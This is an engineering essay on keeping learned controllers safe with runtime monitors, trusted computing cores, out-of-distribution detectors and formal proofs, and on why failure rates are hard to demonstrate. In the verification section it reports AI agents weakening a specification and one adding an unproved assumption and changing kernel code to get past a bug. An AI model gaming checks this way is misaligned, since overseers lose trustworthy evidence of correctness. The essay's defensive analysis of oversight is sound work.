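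Γ is easy to underestimate. If a monitor tracks 13 independent quantities, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval, the probability that all 13 intervals are right is 51 per cent. The chance of an error also grows over time. At ten checks a second, a one-in-a-million chance of error at each check adds up to as much as 3.6 per cent over the 36,000 checks in an hour. The estimate must also remain valid for any controller. Calibrating it on recordings of one controller is not enough, because a retrained controller may take the plant into different situations.

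The bound no longer depends on the learned controller, but it would depend on a learned detector. If the gate relies on a network to detect people on the road, Γ includes that network's misses, and someone has to quantify them.

### When sensors barely separate two situations

Wan and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every gate, whether or not it uses a neural network. Suppose a car approaches a cardboard box that may be empty, so that the car can drive on, or may contain a concrete block. Let α be the probability that the gate admits driving on when there is a block, and β the probability that it refuses when the box is empty. The distinguishability δ measures how well the sensors separate the two cases. If a box with a block sags in 30 per cent of images and an empty one in 20 per cent, a test for sagging separates them by 0.1, and δ is the largest separation any test could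 achieve.

With a block in the box, the gate admits driving on with probability α. The sensor data for an empty box differ so little that this probability can rise by at most δ, to α + δ. But the gate is supposed to admit driving on past an empty box with probability 1 − β. Therefore 1 − β ≤ α + δ, or

α + β + δ ≥ 1.

With δ = 0.1, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.9:

| Block in the box: wrongly admits driving on | Empty box: wrongly refuses at least |
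|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 45% | 45% |
| 85% | 5% |

No algorithm can improve on these figures without better data. For linear sensors with Gaussian noise, Wan and colleagues show that the ceiling on δ grows at most with the square root of the number of measurements, so taking 25 measurements instead of one could raise the ceiling from 0.1 to at most 0.5. If no measurement depends on what is in the box, δ stays at zero no matter how many measurements the car takes.

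When the sensors can't distinguish a dangerous case from a harmless one, there are three ways to keep the system safe. Engineers can rule out the dangerous case in advance, for instance by running the vehicle only on a fenced road where nobody can leave a box. The gate can allow only actions that are safe in both cases, such as steering around the box. If no such action exists, the system can start its fallback. A design that deliberately accepts a certain risk would have further options.

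Slowing down is often safe in both cases and also gives the system time to gather more information. In an example from the National Academies, a car that detects an unidentified object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer until its vision system can recognise the object. The drawback is that the car will also brake for harmless objects such as empty boxes.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

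A monitor can check whether the network is working on the kind of input it was trained for, instead of recognising the hazard itself. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The detector scores how unusual each input is and raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

Inputs can be unfamiliar for different reasons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector for European roads. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's operating domain. The training data may also contain too few examples of a rare European sign, even though the sign is within the domain. Finally, the network may have failed to learn a sign that was in the data, because training favoured the best overall score.

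Dario and colleagues built a separate monitor for each type of problem in a system that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft.

| Monitor | Question | What it checks in the landing system |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Are these conditions the system is meant for? | the aircraft's position and attitude |
| Out-of-distribution | Does the image resemble the training images? | brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges |
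| Model scope | Is the network likely to be wrong here? | internal values, compared with those from earlier correct detections |

Only 64 per cent of the 12,212 training images in a public data set made for this task showed the runway from within the approach path that the operating domain specifies. The domain also requires clear daylight, but the data set has no weather records, so the first monitor in the table could not check for fog. Artificial fog added to the test images did not change the position or attitude, so only the other two monitors could have detected it.

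An unusual input is also only a rough indicator of an error. Networks handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) describes a case in which an image looks valid and the network gives a confident answer, but the internal features that normally support the answer are missing. The paper proposes monitoring those features directly and discarding the answer if they are absent.

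There is little theoretical hope for a detector that works everywhere, because the training data contain only familiar inputs and the detector must reject everything else. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that no algorithm can learn to do this in general. If the same image can come from either the familiar or the unfamiliar group, no rule can sort it reliably, and some of their impossibility results hold even when the groups do not overlap. They found that learning is more feasible when the unfamiliar images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style.

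*A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that a lack of overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not enough to make detection learnable, however many examples the algorithm may request, because any finite set of examples fits infinitely many boundaries. Detection becomes learnable if unfamiliar inputs keep a minimum distance from familiar ones, or if the probability density of either group is smooth. Even then, nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough unless the familiar inputs also lie in a region of limited size.

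These conditions are plausible when a road camera suddenly films a kitchen, but more doubtful when a grey mattress lies on a grey motorway, because the mattress changes only a small part of the image. A developer also cannot verify a minimum distance to hazards that nobody has thought of.

Benchmark results on driving data are modest. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) tests detectors of unfamiliar scenes for a network that predicts the movements of other road users. The paper's own method makes a second network predict the latter half of a movement that the car has already observed, then measures how strongly the error would change the network's internal values. The usual measure of success, AUROC, is the probability that a random unfamiliar scene gets a higher score than a random familiar one, so guessing achieves 50 per cent.

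| What was unfamiliar | Best comparison method | De Vita and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| New cities and weather | 56.8% | 71.0% |
| Right turns | 61.0% | 71.3% |
| Left turns | 55.2% | 70.3% |
| High speeds | 70.8% | 79.2% |

At 71 per cent, this is a clear improvement, but the familiar scene still looks stranger in 29 of 100 such pairs. The size of the prediction error alone did little better than chance, at 51 per cent.

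A safety monitor also needs a fixed threshold, and one that catches nearly every anomaly can raise many false alarms. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reports a false-alarm rate of 69 per cent at the threshold that catches 95 per cent of anomalies, on a benchmark of general scenes rather than roads. Even a much lower rate would be a problem for a monitor that can start a fallback. At ten checks a second, a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand means a false alarm every 100 seconds on average.

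### Assumptions that nobody can check beforehand

Even if a detector's scores improved, engineers would still not know how good it is. The National Academies find that the validity of learned components depends on assumptions that engineers cannot check before deployment, and they single out detectors of novelty and of the edge of the operating domain. For these detectors to be valid, their training data would have to vary in every important way that future unfamiliar inputs will.

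A network represents only those aspects of an image that help with its training task. If a new type of object differs from known ones only in aspects that didn't matter in training, the network may represent it just like a known object, and the detector will then miss it. More varied training data reduce this risk, but nobody can show that they cover every relevant aspect.

Testing has a similar problem. Engineers can hold back some known novelties from training and measure how many the detector finds, but the result predicts performance in service only if the known novelties are representative of the unknown ones. Collecting more of them is partly self-defeating, because a developer who has a picture of a new hazard will usually want to train the network on it.

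The edge of the operating domain is easier to test, since engineers can collect examples from outside it, such as fog, night and unmapped roads. The National Academies recommend that independent teams do this. But a detector that uses learned vision to recognise fog also makes errors, and the estimate of its error rate is reliable only if the test examples resemble later departures from the domain.

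### Finding obstacles without recognising them

The best way to handle these difficulties is to require less of the monitor. To avoid hitting an object, a car must locate it but need not classify it. Classification can even do harm. When an automated test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, its perception system had ignored the pedestrian because its classification of them kept changing.

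*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) pairs a learned driving system with an obstacle detector that uses only lidar and geometry. The lidar sends out beams at different angles, and on a flat road the line between the points where neighbouring beams land is almost level. Where a beam hits an obstacle, the line turns steeply upwards. If the line's angle changes by more than 10 degrees, the detector marks the point as part of an obstacle. The monitor compares these obstacles with the learned system's list and brakes if the list is missing one that the car could hit.

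Because the method is simple geometry, the researchers could prove how tall an obstacle must be for the detector to find it at a given distance. This leads to a speed limit. If the detector is certain to find the obstacle within *D* metres of the car, the brakes decelerate the car at *b* and the system takes *L* seconds to react, the highest safe speed is

*v* = √((*bL*)² + 2*bD*) − *bL*.

For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, braking at 7.5 m/s² and *L* = 0.01 seconds, the simulated car's speed limit was 17.71 m/s (64 km/h), which corresponds to a *D* of about 21 metres. On a wet road with *b* = 3 m/s², the limit would be 11.2 m/s. This *L* is optimistic, because the worst computing times the researchers measured for the detector and the check add up to 0.048 seconds, and real brakes need time to build up force. With *L* = 0.3 seconds, the limit on the dry road would fall to 15.7 m/s.

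The researchers tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, in which 7,565 labelled obstacles posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison counted 7,402 as detected. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and concluded that the detector had missed none of them. They attributed 153 of the mismatches to labels that were too large or out of place, and ten to the detector splitting one vehicle in two. The result is encouraging, though the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves, and many of the 7,565 labels mark the same object in successive measurements.

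In 2,400 simulated runs, a car approached a stationary vehicle from different distances and at different speeds. In a third of the runs, the researchers deleted the obstacle from the learned system's output. Below the speed limit, the monitored car's worst outcomes in these runs matched those of a car that braked from the first moment, which was the best that braking could achieve. Above the limit, the monitored car had more collisions than the car that braked from the first moment.

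### Letting learned information into the monitor

A monitor that cannot identify an object cannot determine whether it matters. Perception Simplex, for example, may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces such unnecessary braking by giving the monitor the learned system's estimate of the lane boundaries. The monitor then brakes fully only for obstacles in the car's own lane and releases the throttle for those in adjacent lanes.

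Engineers normally keep unverified information out of a safety monitor. Some researchers allow it if the learned function that supplies it is independent of the one the monitor guards, meaning that neither depends on the other's output. A monitor that guards an obstacle detector could therefore use lane detection, which neither uses the detector's results nor contributes to them. It could not use the output of a processing step that feeds the detector, because one fault there could disable both the detector and its monitor.

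They ran each design ten times in two simulated situations, again hiding the obstacle from the learned system. With the obstacle in the car's own lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, while both monitored versions always stopped. With the obstacle close by in the next lane, nobody crashed, but the designs differed in how often the car reached its destination:

| Design | Runs completed | Average time when completed |
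|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The monitor can also send the missed obstacle's position back to the planner, so the planner can find a way around it. With this feedback, the car completed 29 of 39 runs in a separate simulator.

The guarantee covers a failure of obstacle detection only while lane detection works. If both fail, the extra link makes a crash more likely. Suppose a lane error alone causes a crash in 10 per cent of cases, an unnoticed obstacle always causes one, and a lane error makes the monitor disregard the obstacle half the time. By the researchers' formulas, the probability of a crash when both functions fail is then 10 per cent with Perception Simplex, 55 per cent with Synergistic Simplex and 100 per cent without a monitor. It is quite conceivable that both would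 fail together, because in the experiment one end-to-end network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data. Low sun or an unfamiliar road surface could spoil both outputs, even though neither depends on the other.

Both designs also leave out many traffic hazards. Their proofs cover stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car, but not a child who runs into the road. A person lying on the ground is well under 0.75 metres high, so the speed limit for that height does not protect them. The monitor corrects only missed detections. If the learned system detects a deer and selects a path that hits it, the monitor does not intervene, because it cannot determine whether swerving would cause a worse crash.

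The lidar also needs clear air. By the researchers' rule of thumb, its range shrinks tenfold in haze and a hundredfold in dense fog, so a sensor that reaches 75 metres on a clear day reaches less than one metre in dense fog. The safe speed must fall accordingly, so the system has to know the current visibility. The researchers leave that measurement to other work. An instrument that measures how much light the air scatters could provide it, and engineers could calibrate the instrument much like an altimeter.

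## The minimal trusted core

Each addition to a monitor, such as an instrument that measures haze, is one more part that has to work. Premise 4 of the transfer argument requires engineers to assure all these parts and make them impossible to bypass. Computer security specialists faced the same task half a century ago, when people with different clearances began to share one computer and nobody could check every program on it.

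### The reference monitor

James P. Anderson's "Computer Security Technology Planning Study" (1972), a report for the US Air Force, proposed putting a mechanism between the programs and the data instead of checking the programs themselves. Whenever a program tries to read or change a file, this reference monitor looks up whether the user has permission and allows or refuses the access. Anderson required that programs be unable to tamper with the mechanism, that the system invoke it at every access, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

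In a control loop, the system always invokes the monitor if the learned controller can reach the actuators only through the monitor. The monitor is tamper-proof if nothing the learned component does can change the monitor's code, memory or thresholds. If the learned component is an agent that can plan and write programs, designers should assume that it may find any route around the core that they have left open. How small the core must be depends on the tools for analysis, which have changed a great deal since 1972.

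The US Department of Defense's 1983 evaluation criteria, known as the Orange Book, used the term "trusted computing base" for all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. A part belongs to it if the policy depends on that part, whether or not its developers had security in mind. For example, a disk driver that can overwrite any memory is in the trusted computing base even if its only job is to move files. Calling a part "trusted" means that a fault in it can break the policy, not that the part is trustworthy. A trusted core is the same idea applied to a physical system, so it also includes sensors and wiring.

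In 1981, John Rushby described one way to keep the trusted base small. A separation kernel gives each program its own memory and its own share of the processor, and lets programs communicate only through channels the designers have defined. Each program runs as if it had its own machine. The kernel can be simple because it works the same way whatever the programs are for. Avionics computers divide their processors in a similar way, so that functions of different criticality can share a processor.

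### What a core can enforce by blocking

In "Kernels for Safety?" (1989), Rushby asked whether the approach also works for safety. A kernel offers the rest of the system a fixed set of operations. If a property holds after every possible sequence of these operations, it holds whatever the other software does. A kernel can therefore rule out faults of commission, in which the system does something it should not, but not faults of omission, in which it fails to do something it should, because one possible sequence contains no operations.

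Fred Schneider's "Enforceable Security Policies" (2000) makes the limit exact for mechanisms that observe a program step by step and halt it before a forbidden step. Let *σ* = *a*₁*a*₂*a*₃… be an execution and *P* the set of acceptable executions. When the mechanism decides about step *aₙ*, it knows only the steps up to *aₙ*. It can enforce *P* only if every unacceptable execution goes irreparably wrong at some definite step:

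if *σ* ∉ *P*, then there is an *n* such that *a*₁*a*₂…*aₙτ* ∉ *P* for every continuation *τ*.

Computer scientists call such a *P* a safety property, meaning that something bad never happens, whether or not it could injure anyone. An example is "The valve never opens above 10 bar." "The tank is eventually emptied" is instead a liveness property, meaning that something good happens at some point. This property fails Schneider's test because the tank may still empty later, however long the mechanism has waited.

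Control systems usually have deadlines. The requirement "The pacemaker sends a pulse within 1.5 seconds of the last heartbeat" passes the test, because a violation occurs at a definite moment. But a core that only blocks actions cannot enforce it, because no mechanism can stop time from passing, and when the 1.5 seconds run out there is no action to block.

Blocking is therefore enough only if the plant stays safe when the actuators do nothing. It is enough for a press that stops without power, but not for a car at 20 m/s. If the core only blocks the throttle, and air and rolling resistance slow the car at 0.3 m/s², the car needs more than 600 metres to stop. In an insulin pump, blocking doses prevents an overdose, but blocking all of them can within hours endanger a patient whose body makes no insulin.

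If people or machines must actively keep a plant safe, the core has to control the plant as well as refuse commands. A Simplex system does this through its backup controller. The backup and everything it needs to work are then part of the core.

### The interlocks that Therac-25 left out

The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), had two modes. In one, it treated patients directly with a weak electron beam. In the other, a beam about 100 times stronger struck a metal target to produce X-rays, which a filter then spread out. A turntable moved the target and filter into place. The unsafe state was easy to define as the strong beam being on with no target in its path.

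Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner's "An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents" (1993) reports that an earlier model, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of the computer. AECL left out much of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead, some of which came from earlier machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died from their injuries.

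Two of the accidents happened in Tyler, Texas. The operator had entered X-ray mode by mistake and corrected it to electron mode within eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software moved the turntable to the electron position but left the beam at X-ray strength.

A different error caused an accident in Yakima, Washington. The check for the turntable's position was part of the program it was supposed to guard. A one-byte variable indicated whether the check was necessary, with zero meaning that it was not. Instead of setting the variable to a fixed value, a routine added 1 to it on every pass. A byte can hold only 256 values, so on every 256th pass the variable returned to zero and the program skipped the check.

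The Therac-20's software also contained the Tyler error, but on that machine it blew fuses and nobody received an overdose. This is close to a controlled experiment, because the Therac-20 and Therac-25 shared the software error but only the Therac-20 had an independent core.

The interlocks had also hidden the error. The Therac-20's software looked reliable because it had run for years without hurting anyone, but it was the hardware that had prevented injuries. Similarly, years of safe operation behind a monitor do not justify removing the monitor from a learned controller, especially since some of Hamilton and colleagues' agents had come to depend on theirs. AECL's 1983 safety analysis had left out software errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹. After the accidents, the company added independent hardware, including a circuit to shut off the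 beam after a single bad pulse.

### What belongs to the core

The Therac-20's interlocks needed input from only a few switches on the turntable, but a trusted core around a learned controller usually needs more. To identify what belongs in the core, engineers can assume that the learned component always issues the worst possible command, and then ask which other faults would lead to harm.

| Part | What the core needs it for | How a fault can defeat the core |
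|---|---|---|
| Sensors | measuring the plant | Ice blocks an aircraft's airspeed probes. |
| State estimator | turning readings into positions and speeds | An old reading makes an obstacle seem farther away. |
| Plant model | predicting where the plant can go | The software uses dry-road braking in the rain. |
| Monitor, switch and backup | detecting danger and responding | The backup is unsafe for this patient. |
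| Clock | starting each check on time | A check half a second late costs 10 metres at 20 m/s. |
| Power supply | keeping all other parts running | A weak battery resets a pacemaker. |
| Actuator path | carrying out the backup's command | The learned controller can still write to the motor. |
| Operating system | separating programs and allotting time | A busy neural network delays the monitor. |

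Only some of these parts are software, so counting the monitor's lines of code can greatly understate the core's size. The F-16's ground-collision monitor, for example, also depends on the mission computer.

The core also includes whatever can change these parts, such as the mechanism that installs updates. Caliptra is an open-source root of trust, the component of a chip that checks other software before it may run. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an error in Caliptra's firmware update process that could have let Caliptra itself run unverified firmware.

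### A network and its monitor on one computer

The simplest way to protect a monitor from a neural network is to give each its own computer, but a small robot may lack the space, power or carrying capacity for two. In *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026) put the monitor and the network on one chip and separated them with a hypervisor, a program that runs directly on the hardware and divides it into virtual machines, much as a separation kernel does. The "rich" virtual machine runs the neural network on ordinary Linux, which the researchers treat as untrustworthy. The "safe" one runs the monitor and the backup controller.

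Two features correspond to Anderson's requirements. First, the network cannot reach the motors directly. It sends its command to the safe virtual machine, which forwards or blocks it. Second, the hypervisor gives each virtual machine its own processor cores and memory. It also divides the cache and reserves memory bandwidth, because the virtual machines share a chip and heavy memory traffic from the network could slow the monitor's access to data.

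The first test system was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motor balances upright by turning a horizontal arm. Its state *x* consists of two angles and their rates of change. The researchers calculated a matrix *P* that defines an ellipsoid of states, *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1, from which the backup can restore balance. The monitor calculates *x*ᵀ*Px* every 2 milliseconds. If the value reaches 1, the backup takes over, and the network gets control back once the value is below 0.1. The monitor also switches to the backup if the network's command does not arrive on time, a fault of omission that a core that only blocks commands would miss.

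The researchers pushed the pendulum to provoke a switch. The network then drove it towards instability, the backup took over and restored balance, and the network resumed control. In 10,000 measurements, the complete exchange with the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period. In a longer test, an exchange could well exceed that period, but the check for late commands would then detect the delay.

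However, the monitor tests the current state, while the Simplex rule requires testing the states that the next command could lead to. The Simplex proof therefore does not cover this monitor. The researchers acknowledge that a bad command could carry the pendulum out of the recoverable region in a single step. They left out the prediction because time was short and the ellipsoid was much smaller than the true recoverable region, and the problem never occurred in their tests.

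The second system was a four-wheeled rover that had to drive along a corridor about two metres wide. Its monitor used lidar distances to define three zones. In the outer two it limited the speed to 1.5 and 1 m/s, and in the innermost it stopped the rover until a person approved further movement. The researchers introduced three problems:

- They replaced the network's output with a constant command close to the top speed of 3 m/s and pointed the rover at a wall. The zones slowed it in time.
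- They threw a cardboard box in front of the moving rover. The monitor commanded a stop within one lidar period, 100 milliseconds.
- They simulated an attack by sending a message from outside that doubled the network's speed commands. The rover swerved more, but the monitor limited its speed near the walls and it finished the course.

These runs show that the switch works against a faulty network, but there were too few to give a failure rate. None of them tested whether an attacker could break through the hypervisor's isolation. The simulated attack used an ordinary message to the network's own program. Three of the researchers work for or have a stake in the company that makes the hypervisor.

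The safety argument for the narrow side zones depends on a speed limit inside the untrusted network. The researchers kept the zones narrow to avoid needless stops, and argued that this was safe because the network's last layer cannot command more than 1 m/s. The simulated attack removed that limit. The safe virtual machine could enforce the limit itself with a line or two of code, and the argument would then no longer depend on the network.

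### How the core grows when it must see

The two systems have the same architecture, but their cores are very different.

| | Pendulum | Rover |
|---|---|---|
| What the core measures | two angles | distances to obstacles |
| Sensors | two position encoders | lidar |
| Operating system of the safe part | Erika3, a small real-time system | Ubuntu Linux, reduced to a minimum |
| Other software in the safe part | control code, partly generated from a model | control code, the robotics framework ROS 2, manufacturers' drivers |
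| Processor cores for the safe part | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Basis of the envelope | calculation | braking experiments |

The rover's core has to read a lidar, and the manufacturer's driver for the lidar runs on Linux. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines of source code. Any one build uses only a fraction of them, but nobody has analysed that fraction completely. Nesti and colleagues also report that ROS 2 sometimes behaved unexpectedly, probably because its code is intricate. The pendulum's software might qualify as a trusted core under Anderson's third requirement, but the rover's does not.

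The rover's core discards lidar points above the rover's height and reduces the rest to three distances: ahead, to the left and to the right. This is enough to avoid walls and boxes in a corridor, but recognising a cyclist would require a trained network in the core.

Engineers can sometimes avoid this growth by changing the task. They could write a small lidar driver for a real-time system, or use a certified safety scanner that reports only whether something is inside a set zone. Perception Simplex similarly uses geometry to locate obstacles without identifying them. Each option keeps the core analysable by limiting the information it has about its surroundings, so the vehicle has to drive more slowly or stop more often.

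### How small is small enough

For a long time, the effort needed to prove code correct limited how large a trusted core could be in practice. The standard example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel that isolates programs from one another. Engineers have used it in drones to separate trusted from untrusted software. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about two lines of C per person per working day.

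AI has drastically reduced this effort. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) proves the safety of xv6, a teaching version of the Unix operating system with 6,657 lines of code. The proof took 102 days, including the time to build the method from scratch. AI agents wrote most of the 1.6 million lines of proof, while the researchers designed the overall plan and the main abstractions. Unlike seL4, xv6 was not designed for verification. The work uncovered 11 bugs, some of which could crash the kernel.

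The theorem implies that no program running on xv6 can corrupt the kernel's memory or enter the kernel except through its official entry point. These are essentially Anderson's first two requirements, proved for the compiled code, so the compiler does not have to be trusted. Any change to the source code alters the compiled program and breaks parts of the proof, but an agent could repair the proof within several hours. A manufacturer could therefore correct an error in its core without paying for years of new proof work.

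In October 2026 the method reached ordinary software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs in search of crashes. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* explains that Claude turned these tests into mathematical specifications and proved that 239 entry points cannot crash under stated conditions. One bug it found appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes.

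Nobody has to trust Claude's proofs, because a separate program, Rocq, checks each one. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, points out that such a checker is small, itself verified, and rejects any invalid proof, so it does not matter if the AI makes things up. The checker is a trusted core around a learned component. Here it only needs to block invalid proofs, because refusing a proof harms nobody and the AI can try again any number of times. Retries can eventually get a bad output past a monitor that makes random errors, but not past a checker that accepts only valid proofs.

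The guarantees proved for the 123 libraries hold only for the properties, inputs and assumptions in each specification, and they cover single-threaded RISC-V programs in a model of Linux. The safe part of the pendulum's computer runs four tasks with different deadlines, so these guarantees would not cover it. A proof that code does not crash also does not show that its answer is right. For example, a braking calculation that uses the dry-road value in the rain can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer.

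Stronger proofs can also show that a program's output is correct. Google DeepMind's agents proved that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Encryption is well suited to such proofs because its correct output is defined mathematically, as is that of a backup controller that follows a fixed formula. Before anyone can prove that a controller obeys the rule "brake when a collision is otherwise unavoidable", somebody has to decide what counts as unavoidable.

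### What a cheaper proof still needs from people

Metz notes in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to specify how a program should behave before an AI can prove that it does, and that designers cannot foresee everything. Getting a requirement right is harder than translating it into formal language, which is becoming easy. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) found in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification* that Claude's formal specifications were arguably valid for 98.8 per cent of the problems in a programming benchmark.

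Help Net Security reports that Anthropic asked Claude Mythos 5 to look for 21 known software bugs by reasoning informally about whether the code was correct. It found eight when it had to infer the rules that the code should obey, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the relevant rule. These rules came from the known bugs, so the second result overstates how well the method would find unknown ones. But the experiment suggests that a short, explicit list of what the core must never do is useful even if nobody attempts a full proof.

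A formal statement can also be empty without anyone noticing. Kaashoek and Zeldovich seemed to have a proof that xv6's files survive a power failure, but it assumed a fresh disk after every restart, so it proved nothing about the files that a crash might damage. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full, and they learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished. They then proved the proper version. On other occasions, agents weakened a specification to make a proof easier, and one changed the kernel's code and added an unproved assumption to get past a bug. The checker can reject a false proof, but people still have to read the final theorem and its assumptions.

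For control systems, the most important gap in the xv6 proof is timing. The theorem covers which outputs are permitted but does not guarantee that any output appears, so an operating system that freezes for ever would satisfy it. A freeze may be acceptable on a computer that only has to keep data secret, but in an aircraft it would also stop the backup controller. A core that has to act therefore also needs a proof that the backup runs before its deadline, based on the longest time each step can take on the actual hardware.

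The proof relies on a model of the hardware. Kaashoek and Zeldovich used the official model of the RISC-V processor and found an error that, under certain conditions, let a page of memory come back into use just after a processor core had withdrawn it. They noticed the error because they could not complete part of their proof. A failed proof will not necessarily expose an error in a plant model, such as the wrong braking value for a wet road.

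## How reliable a learned controller and its monitor are together

Regulators limit how often a critical system may fail, so engineers need to know the combined failure rate of the learned controller and its trusted core. The most direct way to measure it is to run the complete system for a long time and count its failures.

### What failure-free hours can show

If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for *T* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*T*). This probability is about 5 per cent when λ*T* = 3, so after *T* failure-free hours engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that λ is below 3/*T*. After a thousand such hours, they can be that confident only that the system fails less than about once in 333 hours. To show with the same confidence that a system meets aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, they would need three billion failure-free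 hours. A hundred aircraft flying day and night would take about 3,400 years to accumulate them.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) examined possible shortcuts and found none that could demonstrate such rates. One is to record how reliability grows as developers remove bugs and extrapolate. For one program, this method predicted that developers would have to remove 23 bugs, the last of which would take about 340,000 years of running to appear. Another is to test faster than real time. At ten tests a second, engineers could test a system that receives one input a day in 1.3 years, but a flight controller that receives ten inputs a second would still need more than a million years.

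Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated that an observer with no prior opinion who sees a system run for *T* hours without failure should give it only a 50 per cent chance of running another *T* hours without failure. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the chance of a million more is about 0.1 per cent. An observer can be confident of a million hours after such a short test only if they were almost as confident before it.

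A repair can introduce a new fault, and engineers can rule this out only by running the repaired program for a long time. Retraining a network is a much bigger change than a repair, because it can alter every weight. A manufacturer that retrains every month therefore can't simply add up the failure-free hours of all its versions as evidence that the latest one is reliable.

Tests can support more modest claims. If a monitor handles 3,000 representative emergencies without a mistake, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that it fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000. They might then hope to achieve a very low failure rate for the whole system by combining a moderately reliable controller with a moderately reliable monitor.

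### Why multiplying two failure rates is wrong

In reliability engineering, a demand is a situation in which a system must act to prevent harm, such as an obstacle in the road. Suppose the learned controller and its monitor each fail on 1 in 1,000 demands. Multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure per million demands, but this is correct only if the two fail independently.

Suppose instead that 1 per cent of obstacles are hard to see, perhaps because of low sun. Each channel, meaning the controller or the monitor, overlooks a tenth of these and none of the others. Each still fails on 1 in 1,000 demands overall, but both fail on a hundredth of the hard obstacles, which is 1 in 10,000 demands. This is a hundred times the product, even though the channels make their errors independently on any given hard obstacle. In general,

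P(both fail) = *p*ₐ*p*ᵦ + Cov(θₐ, θᵦ),

where *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ are the average failure probabilities, and θₐ and θᵦ are the probabilities for a particular demand. The covariance is positive if both channels tend to find the same demands hard. It can also be negative. Darkness is hard for a camera but not for a lidar, which supplies its own light. Combining different sensors is therefore a good idea, but engineers still need to know the covariance to calculate the benefit.

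The classic evidence comes from Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked 27 students at two universities to each write a program, without discussing it with one another, to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

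Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9 per cent of tests. But in 1,255 tests at least two programs failed, whereas about 126 such tests would be expected if the programs failed independently. In two tests, eight programs failed.

To check whether three points lie on a straight line, some programmers tested whether the angle between them was 0 degrees but forgot to test for 180 degrees. This mistake caused one version to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of joint failures would have been less than 0.01.

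*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students, varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language.

| | Students | AI coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that passed the 200 tests | 27 | 48 |
| Tests in which more than one program failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |

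Redundancy still helped. Ron and colleagues simulated majority voting in every group of three programs, and the average number of failures per million tests fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Airbus has also used diverse software in its flight controls for decades, and Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, knew of no critical failure in those systems. It is hard to establish how much reliability a particular pair gains.

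Engineers cannot settle this by testing for joint failures either. Butler and Finelli describe versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours but fail together once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure, so the engineers might conclude that the versions fail independently and thus underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred.

Two neural networks have more in common than two programmers do, because developers often train them on similar data and build them in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two language models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Their errors are correlated, and the correlation is stronger for models that share a developer or base architecture and for more accurate models. If this holds for perception networks too, more accurate networks will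 make fewer errors, but a second network will be less likely to catch those that remain.

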